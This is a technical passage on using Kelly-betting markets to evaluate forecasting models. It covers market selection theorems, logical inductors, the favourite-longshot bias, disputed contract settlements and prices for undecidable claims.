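Michael Beuoy's *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* uses this market to test forecasts that change over time, such as the chance of winning a game in progress. Each model starts with the same simulated bankroll and makes Kelly bets against the others. When a model updates its forecast, the bets change and a new price clears the market. The models can be ranked before the game is over by valuing their bankrolls at that price.

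In Beuoy's example, two forecasters estimate the home team's chance of winning a basketball game at the start of each quarter.

| Start of quarter | Bob | Alice | Market price | Bob's bankroll | Alice's bankroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.50 | $0.65 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.50 | $0.50 | $45.05 | $54.95 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.80 | $0.66 | $45.05 | $54.95 |
| Fourth | 0.80 | 0.80 | $0.80 | $40.55 | $59.45 |

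Alice and Bob each gave a probability of 0.80 twice and 0.50 twice, so their average scores are equal whichever team wins. But Bob bought contracts at $0.65 that were worth $0.50 one quarter later, while Alice bought at $0.66 before the price rose to $0.80. By the fourth quarter, Bob had lost $9.45.

They then agree and close their bets, so the final result doesn't affect their bankrolls. Alice gained by reaching the later consensus first. That is often a sign of a better model, but if two models overreact to the same news, the one that overreacts first also gains.

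Beuoy tested the method on simulated games in which the first side to reach 100 points with a two-point lead wins. One model used the true chance of winning each point, and the other had a particular fault. The table shows the share of 10,000 games in which each measure, applied to that game alone, ranked the correct model higher.

| Fault in the other model | Bankroll | Average logarithmic score | Average Brier score |
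|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 0.53 per point when the truth is 0.50 | 55.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Uses 0.50 per point when the truth is 0.53 | 76.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Overreacts to the last ten points | 96.0% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| Drifts at random | 74.4% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

The method works best on models that change their forecasts without good reason, because each unnecessary change leads to a bad trade. When a model instead had a fixed error in the chance of winning a point, the scores sometimes did better than bankrolls. Beuoy then tried 110 combinations of correct and incorrect point probabilities, carrying the bankrolls over from game to game. After one game, bankrolls were the most accurate measure in 50 combinations and one of the scores was the most accurate in 46. After five games, bankrolls were the most accurate in 98 and one of the scores in 11, with one tie.

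Carrying a bankroll forward can't fully explain this advantage, because both methods would always rank the models the same way if each model made only one forecast per game. The ratio of the models' bankrolls would then depend only on the difference in their total logarithmic scores. The rankings can differ when models update their forecasts during a game, because an average score counts every update equally, even if nothing has happened since the last one, while a bankroll changes very little when forecasts barely move.

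Even over a long record, a forecaster's share of the money can depend heavily on one moment. Beuoy compared his basketball model with FiveThirtyEight's over 84 playoff games and more than 31,000 plays. FiveThirtyEight finished with about 64% of the money, but near the end it had only 47%. Then Boston scored at the buzzer to win a game by a point. A second earlier, FiveThirtyEight had given Boston a 19% chance and Beuoy's model had given 5%, so FiveThirtyEight's share jumped to 69%. Bankroll rankings share the high variance that Gu and colleagues found in Kelly returns.

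### Does the money go to one kind of strategy?

By assumption, every trader in these markets uses Kelly staking. The proof Ngo hopes for would have to start with traders who use many different strategies and show that the money flows to one kind of trader.

Economists have argued about similar claims for decades. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) traces them to Milton Friedman and others, who argued in the 1950s that competition removes firms that fail to maximize profit. In the 1960s, Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner similarly argued that investors who forecast better would grow richer, and that their trades would move prices closer to the truth. Blume and Easley call this the market selection hypothesis.

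Their own 1992 theorem comes closest to what Ngo wants. According to the summary in Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), if all traders save at the same rate, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their next-period wealth eventually hold all the wealth. If nobody follows this rule, the richest traders need not be the most accurate.

An accurate forecaster can still lose wealth by using a bad staking rule. Suppose the true probability is always 0.60 and the price stays at $0.50. A bettor who knows this probability but stakes twice the Kelly amount loses about 0.2% of their wealth per bet in the long run, while a Kelly bettor with a less accurate forecast of 0.55 gains about 1.5%. Beygelzimer and colleagues note more generally that a Kelly bettor will overtake others whose logarithmic scores are no better, but may also overtake some whose scores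 are better, which makes the price less accurate.

Accuracy matters more when traders can also choose how much to save. Sandroni proves that among traders who discount the future equally, those with accurate predictions become the richest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that in complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible course of events, a trader's survival depends only on beliefs and patience, not on attitude to risk.

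The reason is that these traders plan their spending for every possible future. Each gives up spending in futures they think unlikely in return for more in futures they think likely. A cautious trader gives up less than a bold one, but over a long enough time, the futures that actually occur will be ones that a less accurate trader has largely sold. In *The Market Organism* (2006), a conference draft, Blume and Easley express this as a survival index for a world in which the same probabilities apply in every period:

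survival index = ln β − D

Here β is the trader's discount factor, which is higher for more patient people, and D is the relative entropy from the true probabilities to the trader's. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses all their wealth.

Suppose the true probability is 0.55. A believes it is 0.60 and has a discount factor of 0.95, while B knows the true probability and has a discount factor of 0.94. If both have logarithmic utility, A spends five cents of every dollar each period and B spends six. A's index is −0.056 and B's is −0.062, so A's extra cent of saving per dollar outweighs its five-point forecast error. A eventually owns everything, and the price settles at A's mistaken 0.60.

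The result can fail when traders can't bet on everything. Blume and Easley describe an investor who saves too much out of excessive optimism and therefore comes to dominate the market.

Two traders can also have the same index. If the true probability is 0.50, Kelly bettors with forecasts of 0.40 and 0.60 are equally accurate. Each "yes" multiplies the second trader's relative wealth by 1.5, and each "no" divides it by 1.5. If they start with equal wealth, ordinary luck, such as 55 "yes" results in 100 questions, leaves the second trader with 98% of the money. Later luck will reverse this repeatedly, so the price will keep moving between 0.40 and 0.60.

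Evolutionary finance is a branch of economics that studies investment rules without assuming that investors plan optimally. *Evolutionary Stable Stock Markets* (2003), by Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé, shows that newcomers with a different rule can gain wealth in any stock market unless stocks are valued by their expected share of all dividends. *Globally evolutionarily stable portfolio rules* (2008), by the same researchers, shows that among rules that keep fixed proportions of wealth in each asset, only one keeps a positive share of total wealth from every starting point. It resembles Kelly's rule of dividing money among outcomes according to their probabilities. *Behavioral Equilibrium and Evolutionary Dynamics in Asset Markets* (2020) finds a strategy that, with probability one, keeps a positive share of wealth whatever other investors do.

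These theorems support Ngo's guess that something like Kelly betting would do well. But the surviving strategy needs the correct probabilities, so the results describe how to bet on a correct forecast, not how to find one. Keeping a share of the wealth is also weaker than ending up with almost all of it.

### Small stakes keep less accurate traders in the market

*Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues, 2014) studies traders who bet repeatedly on an event with a fixed probability. The traders never change their forecasts or spend money on anything but bets. If they all bet the full Kelly fraction of their wealth, the most accurate trader eventually owns everything, and the price converges to that trader's forecast.

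With smaller stakes, several traders can survive. In the main simulation, two traders forecast probabilities of 0.30 and 0.80, and the true probability was 0.60.

| Stake | Wealth of the 0.30 trader | Wealth of the 0.80 trader | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 0% | 100% | $0.80 |
| 1% of Kelly | about 40% | about 60% | about $0.60 |

When the price is above $0.60, the buyer overpays, so money moves on average to the seller and the price falls. Below $0.60, the reverse happens. With very small stakes, luck has little effect, and the price stays close to $0.60 even though both forecasts are far from it. Kets and colleagues did not prove this result, but simulations with three traders and with other risk-averse staking rules showed the same pattern.

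The less accurate trader survives partly because fractional Kelly betting moves their effective forecast toward the price. Suppose the 0.80 trader owns almost everything, so the price is close to $0.80. A full Kelly bettor with a forecast of 0.30 has a worse logarithmic score than this price and keeps losing wealth. At half Kelly, the same trader bets as if the forecast were 0.55, which is much closer to 0.60 than the price is, so their wealth grows. By this calculation, the less accurate trader survives if both traders stake less than about 85% of the Kelly amount. Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, derive conditions under which more than one trader survives in such markets.

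Kets and colleagues prove that if the truth lies outside the range of the two traders' forecasts, the trader whose forecast is nearer to it ends up with all the wealth, whatever the size of their bets.

So the outcome Ngo hopes for could make a market less accurate. The average of many forecasts often beats individual forecasts because errors in opposite directions cancel. In an online sports forecasting contest that Beygelzimer and colleagues mention, the simple average of all the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that a market loses this benefit if it selects only the most accurate trader, and looks for conditions that let some differences in belief survive.

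### Which assumptions fail in a logical inductor

Ngo's question is about traders in a logical inductor, where most of the assumptions behind these theorems do not hold.

| Assumption | In a logical inductor |
|---|---|
| Traders have a probability for each outcome | Fails: some traders only look for inconsistent prices |
| Traders use a known staking rule or plan their spending optimally | Fails: traders can use any efficiently computable strategy |
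| The group of traders is fixed | Fails: new traders keep joining |
| Similar events recur with stable probabilities | Fails: each sentence is either true or false, and may resemble no earlier one |
| Each bet settles before the next one | Fails: a proof may take years, and some sentences never settle |
| Traders save at the same rate | Holds, because nobody spends anything |
| Traders can bet on every combination of outcomes | Roughly holds, because a combination of sentences is also a sentence |

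Unsettled bets are a problem for a Kelly bettor, who needs to know the size of the bankroll before choosing a stake. A trader in a logical inductor may hold thousands of open positions whose value differs across plausible worlds, which are the assignments of true and false that the proofs so far allow. Its wealth is therefore a range of values, which may never narrow to a single number.

The definition of a logical inductor also limits how rich a trader can become, because it rules out unlimited profits at limited risk. The published algorithm enforces this limit in much the same way as the Kelly market limits regret. It gives each trader a budget that caps its losses, and sets prices at which the traders as a group can gain almost nothing. The theorem Ngo wants would therefore have to describe how traders divide a limited total, which the definition doesn't determine.

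### Does more wealth mean a truer theory?

Ngo thinks a very rich trader probably has an approximately true model of the world, but he sees several problems with using wealth to measure how true the model is.

One problem is that traders compete for wealth, while two theories can both be mostly true. Suppose that in the example with A and B, ten traders with forecasts near 0.70 had shared A's $60. After the "yes", each would have about $7.24 and B would have $27.59, although all ten had better forecasts than B. Ngo considers adding up the wealth of similar traders, but someone would have to decide which traders belong together, and the groups would still compete for wealth.

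Measuring growth instead of wealth solves this part of the problem. Each of the ten gained about 21% and B lost 31%, and these rates would be the same however many ways A's money was divided. But growth still depends on the other forecasters. If B had also forecast 0.70, the price would have been $0.70, and A would have gained nothing from the same forecast.

Ngo's next objection, which follows from this, is that a contrarian might earn more than conformists who are right more often, because traders make money only by disagreeing with the consensus. GPT-5.5 made money this way with its Brier bets, while a forecaster who copied the market price would have scored better but earned nothing.

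This objection is much weaker for Kelly bettors. If two Kelly bettors forecast the same questions and trade without costs, the wealth of the one with the better total logarithmic score always grows more, whatever the consensus is. The comparison is harder when they bet on different questions. A trader who doesn't bet on a question does as well on it as one whose forecast equals the price. A trader with a narrow theory and one profitable insight can therefore earn more than a trader whose broad theory explains a great deal but improves little on prices that are already accurate.

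A commenter on Ngo's proposal raised the more basic problem that the budgets in the published algorithm are arbitrary. Each trader on the algorithm's list gets half the weight of the one before, so moving a trader from first to twenty-first divides its weight by about a million, but the guarantees hold for any computable order. The algorithm also never drops a trader for doing badly, whereas in the auction a hypothesis with no money can't bid.

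Starting wealth is also arbitrary in a Kelly market, but there its effect fades as evidence accumulates, because each trader's wealth is multiplied by a factor that depends on its forecasts. In a logical inductor, traders choose the size of their own orders. A trader with an excellent model may always buy a single share, so its profit will depend on its order size as well as the quality of its model.

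### Evidence from before the theory

A new trader earns nothing from events that have already happened. Suppose someone develops a model of interest-rate cuts after 100 decisions. The price of a contract on a cut was $0.50 each time, the model would have forecast 0.70 each time, and rates were cut 70 times. A Kelly bettor who had used the model from the start would have turned $100 into $374,000, as in the earlier example, but a trader who starts using it now gets no credit for this record.

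Such a record deserves distrust because the model's author may have designed the model to fit the results. In the extreme case, a theory that just lists the 100 results would have doubled its money every time, for a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical Bayesian method that treats programs as hypotheses, guards against this by halving a program's starting probability for every extra bit of length. A list of 100 yes-or-no results takes about 100 bits, so the penalty cancels the gain. A short theory that explains the same results has a much smaller penalty, so it keeps a large gain.

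Scientists have no reliable way to count the bits in a theory, especially one that needs many side assumptions to make predictions. Ngo argues that this is why they give more credit to successful predictions than to explanations of old data. They still give old data some weight, whereas a logical inductor gives it none.

Crediting a newcomer for old evidence is simple in a market of Kelly bettors with fixed forecasts. The price cancels out when we compare two bettors, so we can calculate what the newcomer would have earned relative to each of the others. In a logical inductor, traders respond to prices, and the newcomer's orders would have changed those prices. Calculating its past earnings therefore seems to require rerunning the whole market, with traders who know that one competitor has already seen the results.

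A related problem is that a corrected trader would have to start again with its own budget. New scientific theories often improve on old ones, and when a new version corrects one mistake, scientists usually let it keep most of the original's credit. Ngo suggests letting traders give money to others or invest in them, so that a successful trader could fund its own replacement. A trader's wealth would then also depend on how well it chose its successors.

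### Hypotheses, traders and judges

Abram Demski, who co-wrote the auction paper, distinguishes two kinds of market participant. Those that behave like hypotheses trade for profit and try to predict future prices, while those that behave like evidence spend money to bring prices into line with what they have observed.

The deductive process, which settles bets as it proves sentences, can play the second role. Demski describes it as a trader with unlimited money that buys every proved sentence until the price is $1. This doesn't disrupt the market, because the process never retracts a proved sentence and only moves money from traders who were wrong to traders who were right.

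Other traders fall in between. One might buy simple sentences on the principle that simple claims are more likely to be true. It makes money if those sentences are later proved or other traders bid up their prices, but some of the sentences may never settle. If the designers trust the principle, they may still want to give this trader a large budget.

In such a market, the designers gave the richest participant unlimited funds because they trust proofs, so it did not earn its money. Wealth can reflect either past success or trust granted in advance, and the amount alone is not enough to tell which.

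Ngo also warns against treating traders as Bayesian hypotheses. A Bayesian gives each hypothesis a probability of being true, and these probabilities add up to one because the hypotheses exclude each other. Traders have no such probabilities, and a trader with a good theory of tides and one with a good theory of elections can both be right. One may be richer because prices in its subject were less accurate to begin with.

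As an alternative, Ngo suggests measuring a theory's truth by how far we should trust it over habits, intuitions or traditions that have worked in the past. Two theories can both earn a lot of this trust because they don't compete for it. A formal version would need to separate traders that use a model from traders that don't, and he doesn't know how to do that. For theories that give probabilities, we could partly measure this trust by the difference between a theory's score and that of a fixed baseline, such as the historical frequency of rate cuts. Unlike wealth, this difference stays the same if ten similar theories enter the market.

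## Reading a price back as a probability

In a market of Kelly bettors, the price is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' forecasts, so an outsider can infer from a price of $0.70 alone that this average is 70%. Other staking rules produce different prices from the same forecasts, and an outsider usually doesn't know which rules the traders used.

### What a price reveals about beliefs

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, analyzed traders who bet everything. Each has a fixed budget, cares only about expected profit and ignores their own effect on the price. Traders whose forecast is above the price spend their whole budget on "yes" contracts, and the others spend theirs on "no". Every "yes" has a matching "no", and the pair costs $1, of which q pays for the "yes". A share q of all the money therefore goes on "yes". If budgets are unrelated to beliefs,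 this means that

q = share of traders whose forecast is above q

At a price of $0.70, 70% of traders have forecasts above 0.70, but the price doesn't show how far above. The average forecast is lowest if those 70% are barely above 0.70 and the other 30% think the event is impossible, which gives 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.49. It is highest if the 70% are certain the event will happen and the others are just below 0.70, which gives 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.91. At a price of q dollars, the average lies between q² and 2q − q². This range runs from 0.25 to 0.75 at a price of $0.50, but only from 0.90 to just under 1 at $0.95.

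Traders may also learn from the price. Manski shows that if they all move their forecasts part of the way toward it, the price stays the same, because each forecast stays above or below it as before.

In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied to an earlier version of this argument and called Manski's example a worst case. Risk-averse traders stake only part of their wealth, and they stake more the further their forecast is from the price. The price then depends on how far each forecast is above or below it, not only on which side the forecast falls. If traders have logarithmic utility, which leads to Kelly staking, the price equals the wealth-weighted average of their forecasts.

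The table applies three staking rules to a market in which two equally rich groups of traders disagree.

| How traders stake | Price if the forecasts are 0.60 and 0.95 | Price if the forecasts are 0.70 and 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole budget | $0.600 | $0.700 |
| Kelly | $0.775 | $0.750 |
| Constant risk aversion | $0.842 | $0.753 |

In the first row, any price between the two forecasts would put half the money on "yes". Manski's condition would then require a price of $0.50, which is outside that range, so the price drops to the lower forecast, where the less confident group is willing to hold either side. In the last row, the log-odds of the price are the average of the traders' log-odds, which gives extreme forecasts more influence.

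The second column shows why Wolfers and Zitzewitz are less worried than Manski. When forecasts are close together, the two risk-averse rules give almost the same price. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's simulations with forecasts spread evenly over ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average forecast unless traders were risk-neutral. Traders less cautious than a Kelly bettor pulled prices toward $0.50, and more cautious ones pushed them toward $0 or $1. Gjerstad's *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* independently reached the same result as Wolfers and Zitzewitz for traders with logarithmic utility.

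Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried to recover beliefs from a real price. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost $0.55, and polls suggested that 62% of people thought he was more likely to win. Under each of seven staking rules, they looked for distributions of belief that fit both numbers. The average belief was between 0.542 and 0.586, while Manski's formula allows anything from 0.30 to 0.80. But their method assumes that traders had the same beliefs as the people polled, and the staking rule matters least when the price is near $0.50.

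Two other datasets gave different estimates of traders' risk aversion. A Kelly bettor has a risk aversion of 1, while forecasts from a football contest fit a value of about 5 and a survey about the stock market fit 1 or 2. The correct way to convert a price near $0 or $1 into an average belief is therefore still uncertain.

Meister claims that the price can differ widely from the average belief even if every trader has logarithmic utility, but the example miscalculates the short position of a trader who is certain that the event won't happen. With a price of $0.40 and another trader who forecasts 0.70, Meister's formula gives an average belief of 0.467. If the number of contracts bought equals the number sold, the average is 0.40, the same as the price.

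Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's paper "something of a red herring", because supporters of prediction markets claim only that prices predict events well. A price can predict well without matching anyone's belief. In the simulation by Kets and colleagues, the price stayed near the true probability of 0.60 while the traders believed 0.30 and 0.80. Testing whether prices match frequencies, rather than beliefs, requires data on outcomes.

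### Hedging

Some people buy a contract as insurance. Wolfers and Zitzewitz exclude this motive by assuming that the event affects traders' wealth only through the contract.

Suppose everyone agrees that an interest-rate cut has a probability of 0.50. Half the traders are savers, who will have $100 if rates stay the same but only $60 if the central bank cuts them. The other half have $100 either way. If all of them maximize expected log wealth, each saver buys 22.5 contracts from one of the others for about $0.556 each. The savers lose $1.25 each on average but have $70 instead of $60 if the bank cuts rates.

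The price is more than five points above the correct probability of 0.50, which everybody accepts. A bettor with that forecast would make money on average by selling, even though no trader has made a mistake, because buyers are paying a premium for insurance.

The total exposure determines the price in this example. If the other traders were borrowers who would gain $40 from a cut, the savers' losses and the borrowers' gains would cancel, and the price would be $0.50. Contracts on interest rates or elections may attract more hedgers on one side than the other. Meister's example of a bet unconnected to traders' finances is whether the number of sunspots will be odd or even.

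### Long shots

Prices may also be wrong for reasons other than insurance. In many betting markets, people who back unlikely outcomes lose more per dollar than people who back favorites, a pattern called the favorite–longshot bias.

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, found a strong favorite-longshot bias on Kalshi. They used 313,972 prices, all recorded within about ten days of closing, from contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. Buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money, while buyers above 50 cents made a small profit. If a five-cent contract loses 60% on average, it pays out only about 2% of the time. Takers lost more than makers, and the bias may be shrinking. They can reproduce the pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities.

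The evidence from Polymarket is less clear. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) studied 588 million trades up to March 2026 in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*. For purchases below 10 cents, they calculated the return before fees and the difference between how often the contracts paid out and how often their prices implied they would.

| How purchases count | Return | Payout rate minus price |
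|---|---|---|
| Each contract equally | −6.3% | +0.24 points |
| All purchases pooled | −19.3% | −0.23 points |
| Each event equally | +4.1% | +0.20 points |

An event here is a group of related contracts, such as all the candidates in one election. Long shots tended to return less in events with many contracts, so weighting every event equally reverses the result. The pooled loss is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −47% to +8%.

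In the first row, buyers lost money on average even though contracts paid slightly more often than their prices implied. This can happen because an error of a given size changes the return more when the price is low. Suppose one contract costs $0.01 and pays 0.5% of the time, while another costs $0.09 and pays 10% of the time. The two returns average about −19%, but the average payout rate is a quarter of a percentage point above the average price. Read as probabilities, Polymarket's long-shot prices were accurate to a fraction of a percentage point on average, but an error of that size can be most of the price a bettor pays for a long shot.

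The bias also varied by subject. Pooled purchases below 10 cents lost 46% in politics and gained 18% in sports, although the interval for sports is extremely wide. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) adds that the bias may change as settlement approaches, because new information shifts the balance between informed and uninformed trading.

Prices on Manifold, where people trade with play money, have a different bias. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, examined 6,150 markets in which users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The final prices implied that 49.4% would resolve "yes", but 45.0% did. In markets about outside events, the gap was 0.9 points. A price of 0.50 on a personal goal corresponded to a 39% chance of success.

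The overpricing appeared within a day of trading, even when the person with the goal never traded. Other users lowered the prices of outside events toward how often such events usually happen, but they hardly did this for personal goals. Markets on outcomes the person would not want, such as falling ill, weren't overpriced.

Correcting this bias using earlier markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, mainly because prices didn't separate the people who would succeed from those who would fail. Mixing a model's forecast with the price also carries the price's bias into the result. For example, averaging a forecast of 0.03 with a price of $0.05 gives 0.04. If contracts at that price pay out 2% of the time, averaging the forecast with 0.02 instead gives 0.025.

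### When the event happens and the contract doesn't pay

A model forecasts an event, but a contract pays according to a written rule and someone's decision about how to apply it. In 2026, Polymarket listed a contract on whether Strategy, a company known for holding bitcoin, would sell any by May 31. According to Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*, Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31, but disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on June 1.

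Before traders noticed the filing, someone had proposed settling the contract as "no". Traders disputed the proposal, and a second decision was also "no". Holders of UMA, a crypto token whose owners vote on disputed Polymarket contracts, made the final decision. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that 98.6% of the voting power supported "no".

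Traders who had bought "yes" argued that the sale took place before the deadline. The other side argued that it didn't count because nobody outside the company knew about it until June 1. Coin360 reports that a similar contract with a June 30 deadline settled as "yes" because of the same filing.

A bettor needs to forecast the judges' decision as well as the event. Suppose a model had given the sale a probability of 0.30, and the judges had a 70% chance of counting a sale if it happened. The contract would be worth 0.30 × 0.70 = $0.21. At a price of $0.25, the bettor should sell, even though the model's forecast alone would be a reason to buy.

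Settlement decisions like this one affect a model's score as well as its profits. Since the sale happened, a forecast of 0.30 should receive a Brier penalty of 0.49. A benchmark that takes its outcomes from Polymarket would record a penalty of 0.09, making the model look much better than it was.

Sometimes a contract's settlement rule differs from the event that people have in mind. Kalshi had a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would leave office as Iran's supreme leader before March 1, 2026. He was killed shortly before the deadline, and Kalshi settled the contract under its "death carve-out" rule, as Chepkova (2026) calls it in *'Khamenei Out' Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi*. Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets* describes a class action that accuses Kalshi of using the clause to avoid paying. The probability that an 85-year-old leader will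 leave office includes a substantial chance that he will die, so it is the wrong forecast for a contract that treats death separately.

### Claims that may never settle

Some claims have no date by which anyone will know the answer. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) starts with cases a market can handle. A contract on "Bob will die" pays when he dies. A contract on "Bob is immortal" can pay $1 immediately, which the holder must return if Bob dies. But "Bob committed the crime" may never settle, and traders can bet only on related events, such as whether investigators will find evidence.

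A contract on a mathematical conjecture usually pays if someone proves it, which is different from the conjecture being true. Suppose everyone thinks a conjecture is 95% likely to be true. They think a proof by 2030 is 10% likely if it is true, and a refutation by then is 40% likely if it is false, because one counterexample would be enough. A $1 contract on a proof by 2030 is then worth $0.095, and one on a refutation $0.02.

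Neither price is close to 0.95. Dividing the first price by the sum of the two gives about 0.83, the chance that the conjecture is true if somebody settles it by 2030. That chance would equal the overall probability that the conjecture is true only if proofs and refutations were equally easy to find.

### How a logical inductor prices undecidable sentences

Prices are harder to interpret in a logical inductor because some sentences are undecidable, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute them. The deductive process will never settle a bet on such a sentence φ, so if only settled bets had value, shares of φ and of its negation would both be worthless. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's holdings in every plausible world. One share of each is worth $1 in total in all of these worlds, since φ is either true or false in each one, so the two prices have to approach a total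 of $1.

The price of φ also can't fall to zero. If it did, a trader could buy one share at $0.50, another at $0.25, another at $0.125 and so on, spending less than $1 in total. Since nothing ever refutes φ, there is always a plausible world in which it is true and every share is worth $1. The trader could then gain without limit while risking less than $1, which a logical inductor doesn't allow. The same argument applied to the negation keeps the price of φ from rising to $1.

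Prices also have to converge. If the price of φ kept moving between $0.40 and $0.60 forever, a trader could repeatedly buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one. In the limit, sentences provable from the axioms have a price of $1, and sentences refutable from them have a price of $0. If two sentences can't both be true, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. These prices define a probability distribution over complete theories, each of which decides every sentence without contradicting the axioms. If φ has a limiting price of $0.30, the theories that include φ have a total probability of 0.30.

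This differs from a 30% chance that someone will find φ to be true. Two logical inductors with the same axioms can have different limits for φ, and no proof will show which is better. No program can compute the limiting prices, and the prices on any given day may be inconsistent.

Even a true sentence can have a limiting price below $1. One example is the claim that the standard axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. For any given length, a program can check every proof of that length and confirm that none reaches a contradiction. But Gödel showed that if the axioms are consistent, they can't prove the general claim. Some complete theories therefore contain the result of every such check along with the negation of the general claim. A logical inductor that learns from these axioms has to give such theories some probability, so the claim's limiting price stays below $1.

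Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh criticize logical induction for ignoring this link between a general claim and its instances. They also object that its prices depend on a chosen set of axioms, when a market should ideally help explain why we trust those axioms.

### Settling a claim by playing a game

Checking a claim on a growing range of numbers can make a false claim look true at every stage. For example, it is false that some whole number is at least as large as every other, but the claim holds among the numbers from 1 to 100, because of 100, and among the numbers up to 1,000, because of 1,000. A contract on this claim that settled this way would look like a winner every day. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable rule for settling contracts or scoring forecasts works for all sentences with four or more alternating layers of "for every" and "there is".

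In one proposal, the two sides of a bet play a game. If a claim begins with "there is a number", the buyer may exchange the contract for one about particular numbers that the buyer chooses. If it begins with "for every number", the opponent chooses. The players continue until they reach a claim that a calculation can check. For the claim "there is a number at least as large as every number", the buyer might choose 1,000 and the opponent 1,001. Since 1,000 is smaller than 1,001, the buyer loses.

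The price is what traders will pay to play the buyer's side. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that it converges, and that the limit is $1 if some program can win as the buyer against every opposing program. It is zero if some program can always win for the other side. This gives different results from logical induction:

| Claim | Limiting price in a logical inductor | Limiting price in the game market |
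|---|---|---|
| The axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction (assuming this is true) | Below $1 | $1 |
| For every program, there is a number of steps after which it has either stopped or will run forever | $1 | The theorem gives no answer |

In the first row, the opponent must name a length at which a proof reaches a contradiction. If no proof reaches one, the buyer wins whatever length the opponent names.

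The second claim follows easily from ordinary logic, so the axioms prove it. But to win the game reliably, the buyer would need a method that takes any program and names a large enough number of steps. Such a method would solve the halting problem, and Turing proved that no program can solve it. The opponent can't always win either, because whatever program the opponent picks, some number of steps is large enough and some buyer will name it.

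A high price in this market therefore means that traders know how to defend a claim, which is a stricter condition than the claim being true. The price can also reflect differences in computing, since traders will pay less for a side if its good moves take much more computing to find. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest pricing the playing programs separately. Stalling is another problem, because their rules let a player pass and set no deadline for a move, so a player with no winning move could put off moving forever.

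### Markets without a fixed logic

The second row of the table depends on the law of excluded middle, the principle that every claim is either true or false. Logical induction assumes this law when it values holdings in plausible worlds. In an earlier draft of the theory, the market maker enforced it directly by paying $1 for one share of a sentence plus one share of its negation. Abram Demski points out that logical induction therefore gives no independent reason to think the two prices should add up to $1.

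Sam Eisenstat has developed a version based on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume excluded middle, so the prices of S and "not S" can add up to less than $1. Suppose S costs $0.30, "not S" costs $0.20 and "S or not S" costs $0.50. Dividing the first two prices by the third gives 0.60 and 0.40, which are ordinary probabilities on the condition that S is either true or false. The same calculation on the proof and refutation contracts gave the chance that the conjecture is true if somebody settles it.

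Demski has sketched a more general market that starts without any logic. Traders buy and sell goods priced between $0 and $1. The goods don't have to be sentences, and they don't ever have to settle. Logical relations come from exchanges that can never hurt the person who accepts them. For example, anyone holding a contract that pays if tomorrow is cloudy and rainy should be willing to swap it for one that pays if tomorrow is rainy, because the second pays whenever the first does. This exchange corresponds to the implication from "cloudy and rainy" to "rainy".

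Negation corresponds to selling short. Someone who sells a share of a good G that they don't own must set aside $1 as collateral, so the combined position is worth $1 minus the price of G. In Łukasiewicz logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1, the negation of a claim likewise has a value of 1 minus the claim's value. Demski's market does not yet have a full mathematical definition.

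In such a market, a price of $0.70 could mean either that the good has a 70% chance of ending at $1 and a 30% chance of ending at zero, or that everyone knows it will end at exactly $0.70. A second contract that pays $1 if the good ends above $0.50 would distinguish these cases, because risk-neutral traders would pay $0.70 for it in the first case and $1 in the second.
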